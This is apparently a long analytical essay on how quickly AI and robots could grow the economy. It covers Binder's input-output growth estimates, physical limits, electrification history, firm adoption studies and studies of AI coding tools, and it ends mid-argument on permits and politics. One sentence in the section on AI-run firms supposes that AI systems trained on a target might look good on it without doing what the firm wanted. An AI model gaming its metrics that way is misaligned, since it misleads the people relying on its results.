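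A near-light-speed spacecraft would need several new technologies, some of which might depend on others being developed first. Accelerating one tonne to 90% of the speed of light would also take about as much energy as all the world's power stations generate in a year, even if none is wasted. A one-gram probe would need only a millionth of that, so Cotra's forecast is much more plausible for a tiny probe than for a ship. For anything larger, the date depends more on how fast industry could expand to power the spacecraft than on how soon AIs could design it.

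## How fast machines could build more machines

A building firm gains nothing from a second excavator if it can't find a second driver. Likewise, a country gains little from building factories faster than its workforce grows. If robots could do all the physical work and AI all the thinking, factories could make their own workers. Robots would mine ore, smelt steel, put up factories and build more robots, which would do the same. The limit on output would then be how quickly the existing factories, machines and power stations could produce another set of themselves, rather than the number of people. Some researchers expect this growth to be so fast that they call it an industrial explosion.

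### How to calculate the fastest possible growth

Damon Binder's series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives probably the most detailed estimate of how fast machines could build more machines. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, starts from input-output tables, in which government statisticians record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points, according to Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026).

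The most recent detailed American tables cover about 400 industries in 2017. For each industry, Binder adds the stock of buildings and equipment it needs per dollar of yearly output, how fast that stock wears out, and how many hours its plants run. He then asks how fast all the industries could grow together if consumers took nothing and every dollar of output went back into production. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find this maximum, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate. In symbols, it is the largest g for which

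x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x is the list of outputs, one for each industry. Ax is what production uses up, such as the electricity that goes into a tonne of steel. Dx is the output that replaces worn-out equipment. B gives the stock of equipment each industry needs, so gBx is the new equipment that lets every industry grow at the rate g. Only one mix of industries achieves the maximum.

For example, in an invented economy with two industries, one makes materials and the other makes machines, and both need machines to operate.

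| | Materials industry | Machine industry |
|---|---|---|
| Output per year | $50 million | $100 million |
| Materials used up per year | $10 million | $40 million |
| Machines in use | $100 million | $100 million |

The two industries together use all $50 million of the materials and own $200 million of machines. If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, $20 million of the new ones are replacements and $80 million are additions. The stock therefore grows by 80/200, or 40% a year. The additions have to be split equally between the two industries, because extra machine factories without extra materials would stand idle.

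A growth rate converts into a doubling time as follows:

doubling time = 0.69 / g

At 40% a year, compounded continuously, the invented economy doubles in about 1.7 years. If its machines ran twice as many hours and still wore out at the same rate per year, they would produce $200 million of new machines a year. After replacements, $180 million would be left, so growth would rise to 90% a year and the economy would double in about nine months. Longer hours help a lot because they get more output from the same machines.

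### The estimate for the United States

Binder replaces human labour by adding two industries to the American tables, one making robots at $30,000 each and one running data centres. In his central case, as revised in May 2026, the economy could grow at 0.79 a year, doubling in ten or eleven months. This assumes emergency utilisation, in which plants run around the clock, as they might in a war, with realistic stops for maintenance. At today's hours, the economy could grow at 0.56 a year, doubling in 1.2 years.

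In the economy these figures describe, construction would make up about a fifth of output, compared with 4.7% today, and machinery 17%, compared with 1.1%. Robot manufacturing would account for only 1.4% and data centres for 0.5%. Most of the work would be ordinary heavy industry, with construction the largest part.

Robots and computing could cost much more than Binder assumes. He bases the computing needed for each worker on an estimate for the human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate spans a factor of 10,000. In his August article, Binder says that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't significantly affect growth. His own tables don't quite support this, since such a rise cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 and lengthens the doubling time to a year and a half. Growth would still be very fast, but the top of the range for computing is more than ten times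 his figure.

The next table shows how the estimate at emergency utilisation falls as Binder takes more into account. Each row includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing cost what the central case assumes | 0.79 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fuel need more equipment | 0.70 | 1.0 |
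| Buildings and equipment take time to deliver | 0.59 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 |

The third row covers two problems, poorer ores and the end of cheap oil. Poorer ores do little harm, because mining is a small part of the economy and iron, the main metal in machines and factories, is plentiful. Energy is the bigger problem. Binder assumes in this row that mining and fuel extraction need twice as much equipment as now, as a stand-in for replacing fossil fuels. But when he models the replacement directly, at projected 2030 costs, growth falls from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Four hours of storage doesn't last the night, so a solar grid would need more batteries or some other source. The table is therefore probably too optimistic about an economy that stops burning fossil fuels.

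The fourth row assumes average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Builders buy materials throughout a project, so an average delay of six months corresponds to about a year on site. A year is longer than the 168 days reported for Tesla's Shanghai factory but typical of the faster ordinary factories. If the average delays were two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the rate before the mining and fuel adjustment would be 0.46.

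The last row is the least certain because it depends on how much people would give up now to have more later. Binder also gives a simpler case, in which an economy reinvests half its output. Both the economy and the flow of goods to consumers would then double every 20 months.

### Starting from today's economy

A fully automated economy couldn't grow this fast from the first day, because today's economy mostly makes things that don't help to build factories. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift in production across 71 industries, without letting consumption fall below its present level. Without construction delays, the output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because both industries are small at the start. Energy output takes 2.4 years to double at emergency utilisation, because energy already makes up a large part of the economy and power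 stations need a lot of equipment.

With construction delays and realistic rates of saving, energy output takes four to five years to double. If half of output is invested and the average delay is six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. If 30% is invested and the delay is a year, the first doubling takes nearly seven years. The number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year. Scrapping homes, shops and offices for parts would save a few months at most, since people still use most of them and few would make good factories.

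Construction workers might be in great demand for the first few years. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and builders, which would make physical goods more expensive before they become cheaper.

The American conversion to war production in the Second World War is the closest historical comparison. The country made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year. Car makers stopped producing civilian cars in February 1942 and switched their plants to trucks, tanks and aircraft parts. But steel output rose by only about a third over the same period, from roughly 67 million to 90 million short tons a year.

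Small industries can therefore grow very fast by drawing on larger ones, which grow slowly themselves. This fits Binder's slow first doubling of energy but casts some doubt on his result that metals could double in months. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the planners wanted weapons quickly and had less reason to build steel mills that would come into use after the war. But new plants took time even when money was no obstacle. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber factory in Michigan in the spring of 1941. It had completed only a few dozen bombers by the end of 1942 and didn't reach about one an hour until 1944.

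The wartime economy had advantages that a robot economy might lack. Millions of unemployed people were ready to work, the government bought whatever the factories made, and officials decided who got scarce metals. Binder's model goes further and assumes a planner who always directs investment to the right industry. A superintelligence might plan nearly that well, but it could get the same result only if thousands of firms followed its plan. On the other hand, a robot factory's output can go straight into further growth, whereas bombers couldn't be used to build more bombers, and wartime production levelled off once the armed forces had enough.

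### How soon a robot pays for itself

Forethought reached a similar answer in 2025 by a simpler method. It expects the stage in which AI directs human workers to be followed by fully automated robot factories and then by nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble things from very small parts. It estimates that the number of robots would at first double about once a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years.

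One of its two calculations asks how long a robot would have to work to earn its own cost:

payback time = cost of the robot / value of its work per year

Forethought calculates that a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in 0.42 years, or five months. It starts from a manual worker's pay of $40,000 a year. A robot would work three times as many hours and, with AI in control, might do twice as much per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. Forethought gets the right answer but prints the fraction, cost divided by yearly value, upside down. As printed, it gives 2.4, which is the number of robots that one robot's work could pay for in a year. Binder gets a payback time of six weeks because he assumes a $30,000 robot that earns $30 for each of the 8,760 hours in a year.

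A short payback time shows that robots would be a very good investment, but not that their number could double that fast. The $100,000 a robot earns can buy another robot only if a factory has spare capacity to build it. Once robots were common, their work would also earn less than a human wage. Forethought's estimate allows for the limit on factory capacity. Today's price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory, because the maker spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the factory had to pay for itself in one year, that share would be ten times as large. Adding this and the extra cost of building in a hurry raises the estimate to one or two years, but it falls back to about one because AI would replace the paid engineers and managers.

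The other calculation compares the value American factories added in 2022, $2.6 trillion, with the value of their buildings and equipment, $5.4 trillion (Forethought writes billions by mistake). At that rate, factories would need about 2.1 years (5.4/2.6) to add as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth. Forethought shortens this to a year or less, because automated plants could run day and night and superhuman management might raise their output.

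This calculation leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories, and the cost of replacing worn-out machines. Binder's estimate is better because it uses input-output tables, which include both. The agreement between the two estimates is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the comparison between output and equipment. Forethought is also unsure of its result. It puts the doubling time at about a year in its main text, but concludes in its appendix that "a few years" is likely.

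Forethought expects the doublings to become faster as robots become cheaper to make. From the experience curves of other industries, it estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before their growth rate doubled. It suggests that the doubling time could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. But the comparison is limited, because rats eat food that already exists, while robots would need power stations to be built. When Forethought extends its most optimistic experience curve until robots use 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, the doubling time falls to less than a second. No factory could work that fast, so the curves can't hold over such a range.

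### What greater intelligence would add

None of these growth rates requires superintelligence. Binder assumes AI that can do what human workers do, and otherwise keeps today's technology. The robots need that intelligence to do the work, but smarter AI with the same factories would at first speed up growth only a little. Running plants around the clock raises the growth rate from 0.56 to 0.79, but that requires only workers of average ability who don't sleep.

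Better management would help modestly. In a typical American industry, a plant that is more productive than 90% of its rivals gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that AI could close about a third of the productivity gaps between plants. The rest reflects location, pricing and measurement errors.

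Choosing different methods could raise the growth rate further, even without new inventions. Automated firms wouldn't need offices, driver's cabs or payroll departments. They could also use machines that are cheaper but wear out sooner. In an economy that doubles every year, the stock of machines would grow about a billionfold in 30 years, so a machine that lasted that long would be a negligible part of the stock for nearly all of its life. Older methods might also become worth using again. A steel mill from 1947 needed many more workers than a modern one but less equipment per tonne, which would be an advantage if robot labour were cheap. With all these changes, Binder estimates a growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

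Superintelligence could make the largest difference through new designs, which would probably matter most in energy. In an economy powered by today's solar panels, power generation takes about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own equipment, according to the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Steel mills and machine-tool makers take less than a month. No economy can grow faster than its slowest essential industry can reproduce itself, so power alone would limit growth to 1/1.6, or about 0.64 a year.

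Binder therefore sketches a much lighter solar power system, with thin panels that last one year instead of 25. In about ten days, it would produce the energy needed to build it, including storage and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. With factories and delays included, the system could double in ten days to a month. The estimate assumes decades of engineering progress and a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. Binder worked out the design with the help of an AI model, so other engineers should check it before anyone relies on the figures.

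When Binder sets the energy needs of today's industries to zero, the maximum growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel then become the bottleneck.

Delays also limit what better designs can achieve. In a simple model from the third part of the series, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

where a is the growth rate if new machines could start work at once, and L is the delay in years before they do. The machines that start today came from the output of L years ago, when the economy was smaller by the factor e^(−gL). If a is 0.8 and L is half a year, g is about 0.6. Machines that were ten times as productive would raise g to only about 2.4, a fourfold gain. The faster the economy grows, the more each month of delay costs, so greater intelligence would have to shorten building times as well as improve machines.

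### Recipes and chips

Input-output tables describe how firms produced things in one year, at that year's prices. An economy made up mostly of machinery and construction would face different prices and might run short of parts that hardly appear in today's figures. Nobody mass-produces capable general-purpose robots yet, so Binder had to approximate a typical robot factory using data on machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment.

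The reply in the third part of the series is that assuming fixed recipes makes the estimate too low, because firms would switch to whatever method suited the new prices. This is convincing for steel and concrete, which can be made by many methods, but less so for goods that only a few plants in the world can make.

Advanced computer chips are the clearest example of an input that is hard to scale up quickly. A chip factory takes years to build and start up, and its machines need parts, such as Zeiss mirrors, that depend on decades of unwritten know-how. Chips are a small part of the economy's cost in dollars, but that share doesn't show whether anyone could double chip output in a year.

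Binder's figures imply that 20 million robots working around the clock would need about 5 million recent AI chips. If matching a human worker took a hundred times as much computing power, which is within the plausible range, they would need 500 million. Chip makers could probably supply 5 million by selling fewer chips for other uses, but supplying 500 million would require new chip factories, which would delay the robots and much of the early growth.

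When Binder gave each industry its own delays, with extra start-up time for chip factories, the growth rate barely changed. But that result is for an economy that is already growing steadily and has ordered its chip factories in advance, so it doesn't show what happens in the first few years. In his discussion of energy, Binder accepts that robots and chips might hold growth back more than power or raw materials, because they need longer supply chains and are harder to assess from basic physics.

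### Customers

Another objection is that nobody would want so many goods. For a while this wouldn't matter, because most of the output would be machines for other factories. But few investors would keep building factories if they expected no customers in the end.

Binder replies that bringing everyone in the world up to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. This answer holds for the first few years, but a tenfold increase is only a little over three doublings, so the known demand would last less than four years if output doubled every year. People would also need money to buy the goods, and those who had lost their jobs to robots might not have it.

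Rivalry between countries could keep growth going much longer. If two equal economies could each grow at 0.8 a year and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would be about twice as large after two years. A government that feared its neighbour might therefore keep building factories for military reasons, even if its citizens had no use for them. This makes forecasts of the growth rate depend heavily on politics.

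### Energy, minerals and the size of the Earth

Growth at this speed would also meet physical limits. technosphere.blog's *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025) argues that AI can't cause explosive growth at all, because better efficiency leads people to use more energy in total and faster production uses more materials. Both effects are likely in an industrial explosion and would eventually force it to stop, but they don't show that it couldn't start.

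How soon growth would stop depends on how far energy use can rise. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now, which allows between 11 and 12 doublings. Binder estimates that covering all the world's land with panels would supply about 330 times today's 18 terawatts, or just over eight doublings, though people would presumably object long before all the land was covered. If output doubled every year and energy use grew with it, energy use would reach these limits in about a decade.

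Oil would run short first. About 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain, and Binder estimates that building an economy five times as large by present methods would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. Natural gas would last until the economy was perhaps eight to ten times its present size. There is enough coal for much more growth, but burning it would be disastrous for the climate.

Metals allow more growth than oil does. Miners would have to use poorer copper ores, and once the economy was ten times as large, mining a tonne of copper might take 3.3 times as much equipment as now. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, though the wires would be thicker. Rarer elements could run out sooner. The lightweight solar power system would exhaust known reserves of caesium and iodine at around 100 terawatts, between two and three doublings of today's energy use, although seawater contains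 plenty of iodine and other designs might not need caesium.

### If robots can't do everything

These growth rates all assume that robots can do the physical work, which remains unproven for building sites. Binder argues that AI able to do every remote job could also learn to operate machines, since people have handled radioactive material by remote control since the late 1940s. He adds that amputees farm and weld with simple two-fingered hooks that have no sense of touch. These examples make it likely that crude hands are good enough for much industrial work, but they don't show that such hands would be fast enough to compete with people. Slow robots would lengthen every doubling time.

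Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is, according to a comment that accompanied an online copy of Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). That is fair, because the calculations only work out what would follow from complete automation. Two other economists, Trammell and Korinek, likewise find that fully automating production would greatly raise the growth rate, even if people still did all the research. They find that automating research alone might not have that effect.

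Incomplete automation would weaken the loop but not necessarily break it. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder says, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers, because everyone whose job had disappeared could take up the remaining tasks. The arithmetic is correct, but it requires the whole workforce to move into those tasks. If the remaining task were repairing machines in cramped places, almost every accountant, driver and shop assistant would have to become a repair technician. AI guidance might shorten their training, but an economy that doubled every year would need twice as many technicians each year until robots could do the repairs.

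## How long firms take to reorganise around a new technology

Even if robots could double in number every year, firms would still have to use them well. A firm that buys a better machine and changes nothing else may gain little. American factories got their first electric motors around 1883, for example, but manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

### From steam engines to electric motors

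In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling. Leather belts carried the power to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) reports that the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and that one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Replacing the engine alone solved few of the old problems, and in large plants electricity could cost more than steam. In the 1890s some owners began to use several motors, each turning a short shaft for a group of machines. They could switch off any group they weren't using, which typically saved 20% to 25% of the coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production,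 so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, so materials took a short, direct path through the factory. With no shafts in the way, cranes could travel overhead. In 1901 Professor F. B. Crocker of Columbia University summarised reports from manufacturers whose output had often risen by 20% to 30%, or more, with the same machines, floor space and number of workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made electric motors, and firms that gained little had less reason to report it, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

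The change took decades. David and Wright found in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999) that American manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause. The table combines their figures with Devine's.

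| Year | Share of machine power from electric motors | Rise in output per hour over the previous ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 15% |
| 1909 | 25% | 14% |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 12% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% | 72% |

The economic historian Paul David (1990) compared firms' slow reorganisation around electricity with the slow start of computers. Edison's first power stations were about as old in 1900 as the first microprocessors were in 1990.

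A superintelligent adviser might not have done much to shorten the delay in electrifying factories just by having the idea sooner. By 1895 some engineers already thought every machine should have its own electric motor, a quarter of a century before productivity surged. But separate motors were expensive. Each had to handle the heaviest load its machine required, so together they often needed five to seven times the capacity of one shared motor. Electricity from power companies became much cheaper only after about 1914. Many owners also had old factories that still worked, which David and Wright consider a major reason for the slow change before the 1920s.

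An owner gains by replacing a working factory only if

full cost per unit in the new factory < running cost per unit in the old one

The full cost includes the new building and machines. The running cost leaves out what the owner paid for the old ones, because scrapping them won't bring that money back. Suppose the old factory spends $80 per unit on labour, materials and power. A new one would spend $65, plus $20 for its building and machines, or $85 in total. Someone starting from nothing would choose the new design, but the existing owner would do better to keep the old factory until it wore out. If the new design cut running costs to $50, its full cost would be $70, and replacing the old factory would pay at once. (All these figures are invented.)

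Large improvements should spread faster than small ones. If superintelligence offered much larger savings than electric motors did, firms would have reason to scrap old equipment sooner, and the delay in adopting electric motors would be a poor guide to how long firms would take to reorganise.

It is also an imperfect measure of how slowly people reorganise. After 1920, hourly wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. This gave firms a strong reason to save labour just as cheap power and good investment conditions made new factories attractive. David and Wright think the surge came from this combination, so better layouts explain only part of it.

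### Why productivity may fall first

When a firm reorganises, its measured productivity can fall before it rises, a pattern the economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson call the productivity J-curve. It falls at first because the firm has to redesign its processes and retrain its staff, and accountants treat this work as a running cost instead of an investment.

Suppose 100 workers make 100 machines a year, and the firm takes ten of them off production for a year to redesign the factory. The other 90 make 90 machines, so measured output per worker falls by 10%, although the firm now owns a better design. The next year all 100 workers make 120 machines. Measured productivity has risen by a third in a year, but the lasting improvement over the original 100 is only 20%. The statistics make the firm look worse than it is during the redesign, and then exaggerate how fast it improves. (These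 figures are invented too.)

According to *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), the three economists calculated that American productivity was 15.9% higher by 2017 than official measures showed, once they counted such hidden investments. There is some evidence of a dip with AI as well. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites US Census Bureau data in which early users of AI in industry had short disruptions and most then improved. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) attributes the disruptions at manufacturers to a poor fit between the new tools and existing ways of working.

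AI could make the dip shallower. Much of those ten employees' work would be cognitive, such as drawing the new layout, rewriting instructions and changing supplier orders, and a capable AI could do it at little cost. Someone would still have to move the machines, and the staff would still need practice with them.

The J-curve also makes it easy to excuse technology that doesn't work. A failed project and a good one can look alike during the dip, and a firm can't tell from the theory how many years to wait before giving up. A firm has more reason to be patient when part of the business has already finished reorganising and improved.

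### When firms lack knowledge, and when they lack a reason

Firms sometimes fail to make profitable changes because nobody there knows about them. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which randomly chosen plants of large Indian textile firms received free management consulting and were compared with similar plants that got less help. Adopting the recommended practices raised productivity by 17% in the first year by improving quality and efficiency and reducing stocks of materials. Within three years the firms had also opened more plants.

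Bloom and colleagues concluded that the firms hadn't adopted these practices earlier mainly because they lacked information. Many firms had never heard of some of the practices or didn't believe they would help. An AI adviser could remove much of this barrier by giving every firm a good consultant at little cost. The experiment therefore gives some support to the view that cheap intelligence will bring quick gains.

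The gain was also modest compared with some forecasts. When Forethought estimates what AI direction could add to human labour, it assumes that better organisation triples output. These consultants raised output by about a sixth in a year, at firms that had a lot to learn. A superintelligence would presumably find improvements they missed, and the benefits may have kept growing. But a factory that already uses the same basic practices would gain less from being taught them.

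Knowing about a better method may not be enough for a firm to adopt it. Football producers in Sialkot, Pakistan, use metal dies to cut panels from sheets of artificial leather. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues invented a die that wasted less material and gave it to a random selection of these producers (*Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, 2017). The die would have benefited nearly all of them, yet few were using it 15 months later.

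Atkin and colleagues suspected that the cause was how the firms paid their workers. Cutters typically earned a fixed amount per piece, and the new die slowed them down at first. Suppose, for illustration, that a cutter earns $10 a day and works 10% more slowly for a month while learning. He loses a dollar a day, while the owner keeps all the savings on material. He therefore has good reason to tell the owner that the die is no use.

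The researchers then offered one cutter and one printer in each firm about a month's earnings if they could show the owner that they could use the new technology. This small payment significantly increased adoption. Atkin and colleagues found no clear relationship between adoption and the ability of managers or workers, the size of the firm or the quality of its footballs.

An adviser of unlimited intelligence could have suggested the payment on the first day, and the firms could afford it. But an adviser that relied on the cutters for information might have made the same mistake as the owners. It would have needed a camera over the cutting table or a test of its own, and the owners would have had to trust its figures over what their employees told them.

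Persuading workers to use a die is also much easier than persuading them to help replace themselves. The cutters only had to put up with a slow month. A month's wages won't compensate a foreman who expects an AI to take his job once he has explained how he runs the site. The firm might have to promise him a job, a share of the savings or a pension, and he might reasonably doubt the promise.

### Whether new technologies now spread faster

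Economists also measure how long technologies take to reach different countries, usually by the adoption lag, which is the time between a technology's invention and its estimated arrival in a country. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, found an average lag of 47 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, updated this research using 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average of 41 years.

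| Technology | Year of invention used in the study | Average adoption lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Tractor | 1892 | 65 |
| Oxygen steelmaking | 1950 | 14 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric car | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile network | 2009 | 2 |

Lags have become much shorter. For each year later that a technology was invented, its lag was about 1.1% shorter, so lags halved about every 62 years. In rich countries, where lags started out shorter, halving took about a century.

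The fastest recent cases are nearly all digital, and every technology in the study invented after 1990 is a mobile phone network. Solar power and electric cars took much longer, but their lags depend heavily on the starting date. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973, so its lag includes decades when batteries were too heavy and expensive for most drivers. Better engineering might have shortened that wait. Oxygen steelmaking reached countries in 14 years on average, as fast as the personal computer, so heavy industry can change quickly when a new process is ready and clearly cheaper.

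Most AI software should arrive almost at once, because it runs over the internet on computers that firms already own. But adoption lags only measure how long a technology takes to reach a country, and firms may then take many more years to reorganise around it. Electricity, for example, reached the United States long before factory owners rearranged their machines.

### What happened when programmers got AI

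Software firms are useful for studying delays that come only from organisation, because nearly all of their work is cognitive and they can get new tools over the internet without waiting for new buildings. If their output rises much less than the speed at which they write code, old machinery can't be the reason.

In June 2025 the head of technology at a medium-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. He measured output in pull requests, which are batches of changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per developer had nearly doubled by the tenth month after the announcement.

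Little changed when the company announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they began using AI and kept rising over the following months. Practice probably helped, but the AI models also improved over that period, and the study couldn't separate the effects of the different models. Strictly controlling for changes that affected everyone in the same month reduced the gain from double to 1.5 times. The company paid for AI tools without limiting their use, so He and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound rather than a typical case.

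The gain was largest in projects begun since 2022 and almost zero in older ones. Old code may hold programmers back much as old factories held back electrification, because it works well enough to keep but is awkward to combine with a new way of working.

Developers also had to review the extra code, and each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests as before. Within months of the announcement, automated checks covered more of the code than human reviewers did, and the people who still reviewed it increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers had to undo changes at the same rate as before, so quality did not obviously drop, though problems such as code that is hard to modify may take years to appear.

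*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 developers to follow the gain beyond pull requests, towards software that people can use. It compares developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of tools that complete lines of code, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

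| What developers produced | Amount after adopting AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Some of the drop may come from differences in what each row measures. AI can write long-winded code, so 17 times as many lines needn't contain 17 times as much useful work. A release may also contain more new features than it used to, so 30% more releases could understate the gain. The developers chose whether to use AI, although Demirer and colleagues matched them carefully and found no difference in their earlier trends.

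Even so, much of the gain disappeared before anything reached customers, and customers' response limited it further. The number of new apps in four large marketplaces rose overall, but judging by ratings and download counts, people didn't spend more time on new apps or download more of them in the first three months after launch. The new apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

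Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain by how badly AI's output substitutes for the human work that follows it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This number measures how easily one input replaces another, and below 1 the inputs are complements. With equal weights, which are an assumption made here for simplicity, the formula for a single stage is

output = (½ × A^(−3) + ½ × H^(−3))^(−1/3)

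A is the work that AI speeds up and H is the human work, and both start at 1. The elasticity of 0.25 gives an exponent of (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. If H stays the same, doubling A raises output by 21%, and increasing A without limit raises it by at most 26%. If both double, output doubles.

This result depends on H staying fixed. People had to check much of what the AI tools of 2022 to 2026 produced, and the estimate of 0.25 reflects that. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI had already begun to take over the checking. If AI could do that reliably, and then the testing and release too, the human part of the process would shrink and the 26% limit would no longer apply. The low elasticity describes firms that have added AI to one stage of their work, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if AI did every stage.

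Outside software, AI agents were still uncommon in 2026. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were using agents on a large scale, up from 27% a year before. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. Organisations were still trying to capture more of the benefits their workers got from using AI individually.

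IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* draws on a survey in May and June that received 1,719 responses. Of all respondents, 12% were using agents on a large scale in IT but only 3% in manufacturing. Many of the respondents' organisations presumably don't manufacture anything, so the 3% understates use among those that do. Still, the stagnation at smaller organisations matters for construction, where most firms are small.

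### Firms run entirely by AI

A firm without people could avoid many of these delays, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay on fully automated firms. A human firm can't copy its best manager, and it loses much of what she knows when she leaves. An AI firm could copy its best manager into every office, along with everything that manager had learned. It could also copy a whole team that worked well together, and its leadership could follow far more of the firm's daily work than a human chief executive can.

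A firm staffed by copies of one AI system wouldn't need to retrain anyone. If one copy found a better way to schedule plasterers, the others could use it the same day. An AI cutter wouldn't hide the merits of a new die to protect its pay, although AI systems trained to meet a target might learn to look good on that target instead of doing what the firm wanted. Copying also spreads mistakes. If the same AI manages a thousand sites and misjudges wet ground, all of them may have the same problem in the first wet week.

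The Indian experiment gives some support to Patel's view. Bloom and colleagues asked why better firms hadn't driven the badly managed ones out of business, and concluded that limits on managers' time had kept good firms from expanding. Unlimited copies of a good manager would remove that limit, so old firms that couldn't be persuaded to change might then have to change or lose their customers to competitors.

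Ordinary competition replaces old firms with new ones slowly. In the United States, roughly 8% to 10% of firms with employees are in their first year, and a similar share close each year. But new firms are small and account for only about 2% of jobs. If each year's new firms took 2% of the market and never grew or closed, firms founded over ten years would together hold only a fifth of the market.

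AI-run firms would have to grow much faster than that. If they began with 1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would have 64% after six years. A company that sells software or advice might manage this, because it can copy its staff and rent more computers, but a steelmaker would have to double its number of mills every year. Binder's estimate of a doubling in less than a year applies to a whole economy that already makes its own robots and puts all its output into growth. A new firm would have to start in today's economy, where mills take years to build and machine-tool suppliers have other customers.

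Such a firm could buy old mills instead of building new ones. It would get the machines at once, but also their awkward layout, and by the rule for replacing a factory it might do best to keep both for years. It could still improve scheduling, purchasing and maintenance in the first few months. Owners would probably ask more for their mills once they realised how much a buyer with better management could earn from them.

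Construction is easier to enter than steelmaking. A builder can rent cranes, order materials for each job and hire subcontractors, so an AI-run builder could start with little more than money and a licence. It could quickly take work from badly run competitors. But it would hire the same plumbers and plasterers as them, and until it had robots, its advantage would come mostly from design and planning. Human-run competitors could also use AI to plan their sites, which would reduce that advantage.

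An AI-run company might do better to buy a retiring builder's business. It would get the yard, the vans and a crew that knew the local ground, and would need to replace only the office. But if it kept paying the crew by the piece, they would have the same reason as the cutters in Sialkot to reject any method that slowed them down at first.

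## Permits, consent and politics

Even with a perfect plan and a loyal crew, an AI-run builder would need permission from people who don't work for it. A planning office has to approve the drawings, a utility has to connect the power, and neighbours may go to court. Some of these people are slow because they lack staff or information. Others understand the plan and oppose it because it would cost them money or spoil the place where they live.

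### A water system that everyone knows how to build

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama argues in *Superintelligence Isn't Enough* (2026) that a shortage of intelligence isn't what limits economic growth today. Some of his reasons are physical, such as finite resources and the need to test prototypes, but his best example is political. An engineer from a leading AI company claimed that AI could soon bring clean water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good city water system looks like.

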